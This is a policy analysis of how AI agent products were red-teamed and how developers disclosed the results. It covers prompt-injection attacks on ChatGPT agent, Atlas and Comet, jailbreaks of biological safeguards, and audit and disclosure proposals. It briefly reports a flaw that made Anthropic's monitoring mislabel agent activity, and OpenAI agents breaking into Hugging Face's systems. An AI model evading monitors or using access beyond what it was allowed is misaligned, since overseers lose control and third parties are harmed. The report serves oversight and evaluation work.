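| CAISI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, whole product | Fixed within one business day | Product covered, but injection scores only for the model |
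| UK AISI, May to August 2025 | Biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | Repairs throughout | Covered, with attacks on early versions |
| Radware, June 2025 | Deep research with Gmail | Fixed in early August | Not covered, since the connector came later |
| Radware, September 2025 | ChatGPT with connectors and memory | Fixed on 16 December | No scores for either in the ChatGPT agent card |
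| Users, October 2025 | Atlas, agent mode | No specific repair reported | No card for Atlas |
| Brave, 2025 | Comet, page summaries | Fixes in July and August, which Brave later found incomplete | No card for Comet |
| Roesner and Kohlbrenner, early 2026 | Atlas, access across websites | OpenAI declined the report | No card for Atlas |

A developer's card can still be accurate even if a later attack succeeds on the version tested. Radware's finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's conclusion about deep research, because that conclusion covered only a single evaluation that didn't include a mailbox.

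Why a test missed an attack affects what the developer should do next. Radware's first finding points to a gap in coverage, which OpenAI could have closed by attacking the connector before releasing it. CAISI's attack is harder to classify. The product had been red teamed, but the attack was new and required an unusual combination of two skills. More hours from the same kind of tester might not have found it, but a team with both skills did.

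Fast repair is evidence for the developers' policy of relying partly on their response after launch, and CAISI's case is the best example. Repairs took longer after Radware's two reports, about six or seven weeks for the first and 11 to 15 weeks for the second. One likely reason CAISI's case was faster is that a developer can fix an ordinary software flaw without changing the model, and blocking one step is enough to stop an attack that needs several. OpenAI didn't say which step it blocked in CAISI's attack. Working closely with a government team may also have been quicker than receiving reports through a bounty platform.

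CyberScoop reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak against Claude so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguard architecture.

Users are exposed from the moment a feature is released, so repair time is also only part of their exposure. Radware took two weeks to report the flaw in the Gmail connector, and OpenAI took more than six weeks to fix it, so users were exposed for about two months. If a criminal had found the flaw first, OpenAI would have had to notice the attack itself. Radware said that an affected company would have had almost no chance of noticing, because the data left from OpenAI's servers. These cases show that OpenAI can fix flaws that researchers report, but they don't show how quickly it detects an attack that nobody reports.

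### Who looks and who publishes

The number of published flaws depends heavily on how many people are looking. Suppose two agents are equally secure, but 20 research teams study the more popular one and only two study the other. If each team has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, the chance that at least one team finds one is 88% for the popular agent and 19% for the other. The popular agent would probably have the worse public record.

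The number of flaws found also depends on access. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) examined Browser Use in depth because its code is open, and found a critical flaw in the project's only security mechanism. It argued that closed products with similar designs probably have related weaknesses. That is plausible, but outsiders couldn't inspect those products in the same way, and the products may have hidden defences.

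Most of the companies and researchers who found these attacks had something to gain. Radware sells protection for AI agents and advertised that protection at the end of its report on deep research. Brave competes with Comet and Atlas, and employs two of the four researchers who wrote the eight-agent study by Ukani and colleagues. The University of Washington, where Roesner and Kohlbrenner work, says that gifts from Microsoft partly funded their study, which included Microsoft's Edge. These interests influence which products people examine and how alarming the headlines are, but a reproducible attack is still real, and OpenAI confirmed Radware's.

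Companies and governments also choose what to release. CAISI and the UK institute tested under voluntary agreements, and the public learned the details from an OpenAI post that presents the work as a success. A finding that OpenAI couldn't fix would have suited that post much less. Academic researchers are more likely to publish an unresolved problem, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner did after OpenAI declined their report.

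Failed attacks are the least visible results. Ukani and colleagues published the five measurements in which no agent had a problem, including one that checked whether agents used encrypted connections when available. Radware, Brave and the Atlas users reported attacks that worked. A team that spent a month attacking Gemini in Chrome or Claude for Chrome and found nothing would have had little reason to write a paper, although the result would help anyone choosing a browser.

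Bug bounties could correct part of this bias by paying people to examine products that would otherwise attract little attention. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute broadly supported such programmes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But bounty results show only the successes unless the developer publishes how many people took part and how long they tried.

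## How outside reviewers judged the disclosures

Most outside reviewers thought developers disclosed too little about how they had tested their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, found no public information for more than half of its safety fields. The index recorded whether information existed but did not assess its quality. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, did assess the content of ChatGPT agent's system card. It rated OpenAI's work about level with Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than every other AI company's.

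### How the AI Agent Index worked

The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, or 1,350 fields in all. They chose the agents from 95 candidates. Each had to be popular or come from a major developer, and the public had to be able to use it for general tasks with little setup. The final list had 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

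Seven of the researchers gathered the information from public documents, websites and demos, with a cut-off of 31 December 2025. They did not attack the agents or run any other tests. Each researcher covered a fixed set of fields across all the agents, which helped keep the standard consistent, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. They had to settle discrepancies in only 37 fields.

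Developers had four weeks to correct their entries in the AI Agent Index. Only 23% responded, and four of 30 gave substantive comments. The response rate for the previous edition was 36%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*. Staufer and colleagues attribute the drop to the earlier edition's academic groups, which replied more often. The low response rate matters because developers are the most likely to notice when a researcher has missed a document.

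Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety: guardrails, sandboxing (isolating the agent from other systems), the risks evaluated, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents.

| Type of agent | Safety fields | Fields with no information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96 | 42 | 44% |
| Browser | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Business platform | 104 | 69 | 66% |
| All | 240 | 135 | 56% |

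Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. They counted four agent-specific cards, covering ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four came from companies that also build the underlying models.

Leon Staufer, the study's lead author, argued in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by documenting the language model and saying little about the agent built on it. OpenAI's deep research agent supports his argument, because its exposure to prompt injection changed when the company connected it to mailboxes, and a document about the model alone would not have shown this.

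Staufer also said that developers disclosed much more about what their agents can do than about safety. That is surely true of product descriptions, but the gap in test results is smaller, and many of these companies published few results of any kind. Developers published capability benchmarks for nine of the 30 agents and internal safety results for five.

### What a filled field proves

The AI Agent Index entry for ChatGPT agent summarises OpenAI's prompt injection evaluation as "internal datasets". It omits how often the attacks succeeded and the fact that no score covered connectors. Across the database, non-empty fields average 14 words, which leaves little room to describe the configuration tested.

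The count of empty fields also gives a bug bounty the same weight as third-party testing. Claude Code was the only one of the 30 agents with information in all eight safety fields, which makes it the best documented by this measure, but not necessarily the safest or most thoroughly tested.

Several of the published counts conflict. In their case study of ChatGPT agent, Staufer and colleagues call it one of two systems with an agent-specific card, but elsewhere they count four. They may have used a stricter definition in the case study or kept a number from an earlier draft. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which appears in both counts, isn't one of the 30 agents in the database, so only three of the 30 have such a card.

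The figures for third-party testing are harder to reconcile. If 23 agents have no information, seven should have some, but the paper names only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. The seven may include agents with looser evidence, such as HubSpot's business agents, which a security firm tested but for which HubSpot published no method or results. Claude Code is not named, even though it supposedly has information in every safety field.

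ChatGPT agent is also missing, which is a clear error because its entry in the AI Agent Index lists external evaluations and red teaming by SecureBio. The entry omits the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, even though the system card it cites includes their attacks on the biological safeguards. It also lists no known incidents, although by September 2025 OpenAI had described how CAISI took over a user's session.

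In February 2026 the University of Cambridge reported that 198 of 1,350 fields were empty, but the later paper has 227 empty fields. In the February figures, browser agents had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 64% compared with 63% for business platforms. In the paper, business platforms have the largest share. Browser agents have only 40 safety fields, so a single correction changes their share by 2.5 percentage points, and the order of the two groups is not very reliable.

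These errors don't change the main finding. Even if the researchers had overlooked third-party tests of five more agents, 18 of the 30 would still have no public information on such testing. The errors matter more to someone looking up a single product, because one missed document can make a tested agent look untested.

The method may also become less reliable over time. Staufer and colleagues looked for documents about the agent and excluded features of the underlying model. OpenAI moved its agent tests into general model cards during 2026, so a future count of agent-specific cards could fall even if developers tested their agents just as much. Counting published tests of the agent, wherever they appear, would avoid this problem.

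### AI Lab Watch on ChatGPT agent

AI Lab Watch reviewed the card about a week after the launch, focusing on severe risks. It considered ChatGPT agent the first OpenAI product whose safety case relied on safeguards. OpenAI had argued that its earlier models lacked dangerous capabilities.

The reviewer thought OpenAI's separate scores for the model and its monitor showed that the biological safeguards were moderately robust. But testers had found vulnerabilities and OpenAI had fixed them, so "it's unclear how hard it is to find vulnerabilities" in the repaired product.

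OpenAI never reported retesting the seven known universal attacks against the launched agent. Even if all seven had failed, that would only partly answer the question, because readers would not know how much work it would take to find an eighth.

One way to estimate how many attacks remain undiscovered is to have two teams search separately and count the attacks that both find. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. Suppose one team finds seven attacks and the other finds five. If both teams found four of the same attacks, the estimated total is 7 × 5 / 4, or about nine, and the teams have missed about one. If they found only one of the same attacks, the estimate rises to 35, with 24 still undiscovered.

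The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all attacks are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. Still, a developer could publish the three counts without revealing any attack technique.

AI Lab Watch thought the weakest part of OpenAI's argument was the assumption that users couldn't keep a jailbreak working. It also doubted that bans would help much, because a banned user can open another account. OpenAI published no measure of how often it catches people who return.

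The reviewer was harsher about security against model theft. OpenAI gave the subject one paragraph and did not clearly say whether it met its own standard for a High capability model. That standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to meet it.

AI Lab Watch and the AI Agent Index also seem to disagree about autonomy. The Index lists several autonomy evaluations for ChatGPT agent, including software engineering and research tasks. AI Lab Watch wrote that OpenAI didn't seem to measure autonomy, although OpenAI's plans for dealing with misaligned models depend on that capability. Presumably AI Lab Watch didn't think these tasks measured the right thing. The Index records only whether a test exists, so readers can't use it to settle this kind of dispute.

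The favourable overall rating does not contradict these criticisms, because most agents came with no safety results to criticise. The review is less useful on prompt injection, which it hardly covered.

### Terse summaries and short tests

Willison, writing as a potential user on the day Atlas launched, asked for a fuller account of its defences. He also complained that the main defence seemed to be the user carefully watching the agent at all times. That is a weak defence for a product whose appeal is that it works while the user does something else.

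Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), who studied frontier models more generally, made similar complaints in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They wrote that many red teaming campaigns produce "only terse system card summaries" that give little detail on method and leave almost no way to reproduce the tests. They also criticised testers for stopping as soon as harmful content appears. Stopping there doesn't show whether the user could do anything with the content, or could have found it with a search engine.

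OpenAI's novice study is a partial exception, because it compared people who had the agent with people who had search engines. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing the agent group's performance by the search engine group's. The ratio was about 1.13 for the abrin quiz and 0.98 for the anthrax quiz, where 1 means the groups performed equally well.

Their measure would have suited this study poorly, though, because people without the agent already scored 45% and 38%. Even perfect scores with the agent would have produced ratios of only 2.2 and 2.6, below the ratio of 5 they give as an example of an effect large enough to worry about. Their statistical advice is more useful. They want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and claims of safety to rest on evidence that the effect lies within stated limits. OpenAI tested against a stated limit, but set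 it at a large effect.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed third-party testing as of December 2025 and called public reporting on it sparse and inconsistent. Some cards mention outside testers without naming them, as Google DeepMind's often do. Testers often get only days and rarely more than a few weeks. The model can also change during the test, as ChatGPT agent appeared to do while SecureBio was evaluating it.

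This assessment relies partly on the direct experience of the people who wrote it, since there is little published literature. Several work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work if audits became standard. But they know things about access and deadlines that don't appear in any card, and the vague descriptions of testers in the cards for deep research and ChatGPT agent fit what they report.

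The safety policies behind the cards also scored poorly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest scorer on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard can't fully explain the low scores.

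Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. This helps explain why readers of ChatGPT agent's card couldn't tell whether the remaining risk was small enough. As with the Index, the scores measure whether companies wrote down commitments, not whether they keep them.

### Fuller cards

Some researchers proposed better forms for developers to fill in. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would have developers report whether their results came from a different version than the one they released, which evaluations they ran but left out, and how they balance openness against the risk of misuse. A survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), recommends a report that includes the agent's tools, memory, guardrails and autonomy, red teaming results, and 95% confidence intervals. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want a card that developers keep updating with flaws and their fixes.

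ChatGPT agent's card would have met some of these requests.

| Proposed item | What OpenAI published in the card |
|---|---|
| Tools, memory and guardrails | Described, with some defences withheld |
| Whether the tested version differs from the released one | Stated for the 16 biosafety specialists, not for FAR.AI or the prompt injection testers |
| Evaluations run but not reported | No list |
| Reasons for withholding details | Given for attack details |
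| Confidence intervals | Margins of error for the novice study, but not even the number of cases for prompt injection |
| Flaws and fixes after release | None, as the card has no notes after July 2025 |

The request for unreported evaluations may be the most valuable. Suppose 5% of attacks on an agent succeed, and the developer runs five separate tests of 40 attacks each. The chance that at least one test has no successful attacks is 1 − (1 − 0.95⁴⁰)⁵, or about 50%. A developer that published only that test would be reporting a true result but badly misleading readers. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic did this, but readers of a card cannot rule it out.

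None of the items in the table would reveal how many people tested a product or how long they worked, and developers would still choose what to write. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concedes that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, and suggests third-party audits as a complement to cards. It also warns against "safetywashing", in which a company publishes metrics that make it look safe but do little to improve safety. Longer forms could make safetywashing easier if nobody checks the answers.

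### Audits with access to confidential evidence

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors use non-public evidence to verify developers' safety claims. They compare system cards to financial statements, which a company prepares and an outside auditor checks.

The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. At higher levels, they check more for themselves and examine the whole organisation. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The proposal recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible.

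An auditor could have checked whether the seven attacks on ChatGPT agent still worked and whether OpenAI's redactions were reasonable. Under the proposal, each conclusion would come with the conditions it depends on and would lapse when they no longer hold. For example, an audit of ChatGPT agent with memory off would not cover a version with memory on.

Financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, and auditors can have good reason to keep their clients happy. Enron, for example, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues therefore want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties. OpenAI's card doesn't disclose FAR.AI's ties.

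### Evaluators inside the company

By September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work. Evaluators would usually work in the developer's offices, use its internal systems, read its documents and interview its staff.

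In one of two initial trials, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. The employee found several unknown vulnerabilities, including one that could cause the company's software to mislabel an agent's activity and make that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

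METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even inside the company, they couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material to review in that time that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt.

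However, the proposal focuses on how developers use AI internally, and its minimum scope does not include safeguards on customer products. An evaluator could spend a year on that scope without learning whether a browser agent resists hostile web pages. Extending the arrangement to product launches would be fairly natural, since an evaluator inside the company could see which version the company tested and which it shipped.

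### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The companies' wording makes violations even harder to establish. For example, OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Anthropic promises external evaluations "as appropriate".

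Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. Neither duty requires them to publish how many hours testers worked or which configuration they attacked.

In the EU, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This clause covers the testers' skill and independence, which the cards often leave unclear, but it doesn't cover hours of testing or tested configurations. It refers to models, so it doesn't clearly apply to an agent product built on one. Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the office may learn more than customers do.

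Illinois' SB 315 goes further on outside checks by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance with the law each year.

All three measures mainly cover catastrophic or systemic risks. A prompt injection that steals a person's emails would probably fall outside them, even if it happened to thousands of people. They therefore give developers little reason to report more about prompt injection.

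### Developers' objections

OpenAI says it objects to fuller disclosure because the details would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues accept that some secrecy is legitimate but think it explains far too little of what is currently missing. They are right about most of the missing items, such as how many hours testers spent and which version they tested.

Charnock and colleagues also expect developers to worry that evaluators in their offices might learn trade secrets, find something that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to lawsuits, or take up the time of busy staff. The risk to trade secrets is the easiest to manage, because banks and nuclear plants already admit inspectors under confidentiality rules. Companies could also bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a time, which might make them less of a risk than the developer's own employees.

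The more serious worry is legal, because a developer that invites evaluators in could create evidence for a future lawsuit, while a competitor that refuses avoids the problem. In a similar situation, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Agreed procedures for handling court demands would reduce the risk but not remove it.

The effort seems modest compared with what evaluators might prevent. METR's first trial took one evaluator three weeks, plus the time of Anthropic's staff. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The bigger obstacle may be that few organisations are qualified to do this work, and they would have to take people away from testing products before launch.

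Developers could also fairly complain that disclosing more exposes them to more criticism. AI Lab Watch could question OpenAI's biological safeguards because OpenAI had published scores for them. Perplexity published no safety evaluation of Comet, so reviewers had no results to dispute. The Index partly corrects for this by counting Comet's missing information against it. A legal duty to disclose would do more, because companies could no longer avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing.
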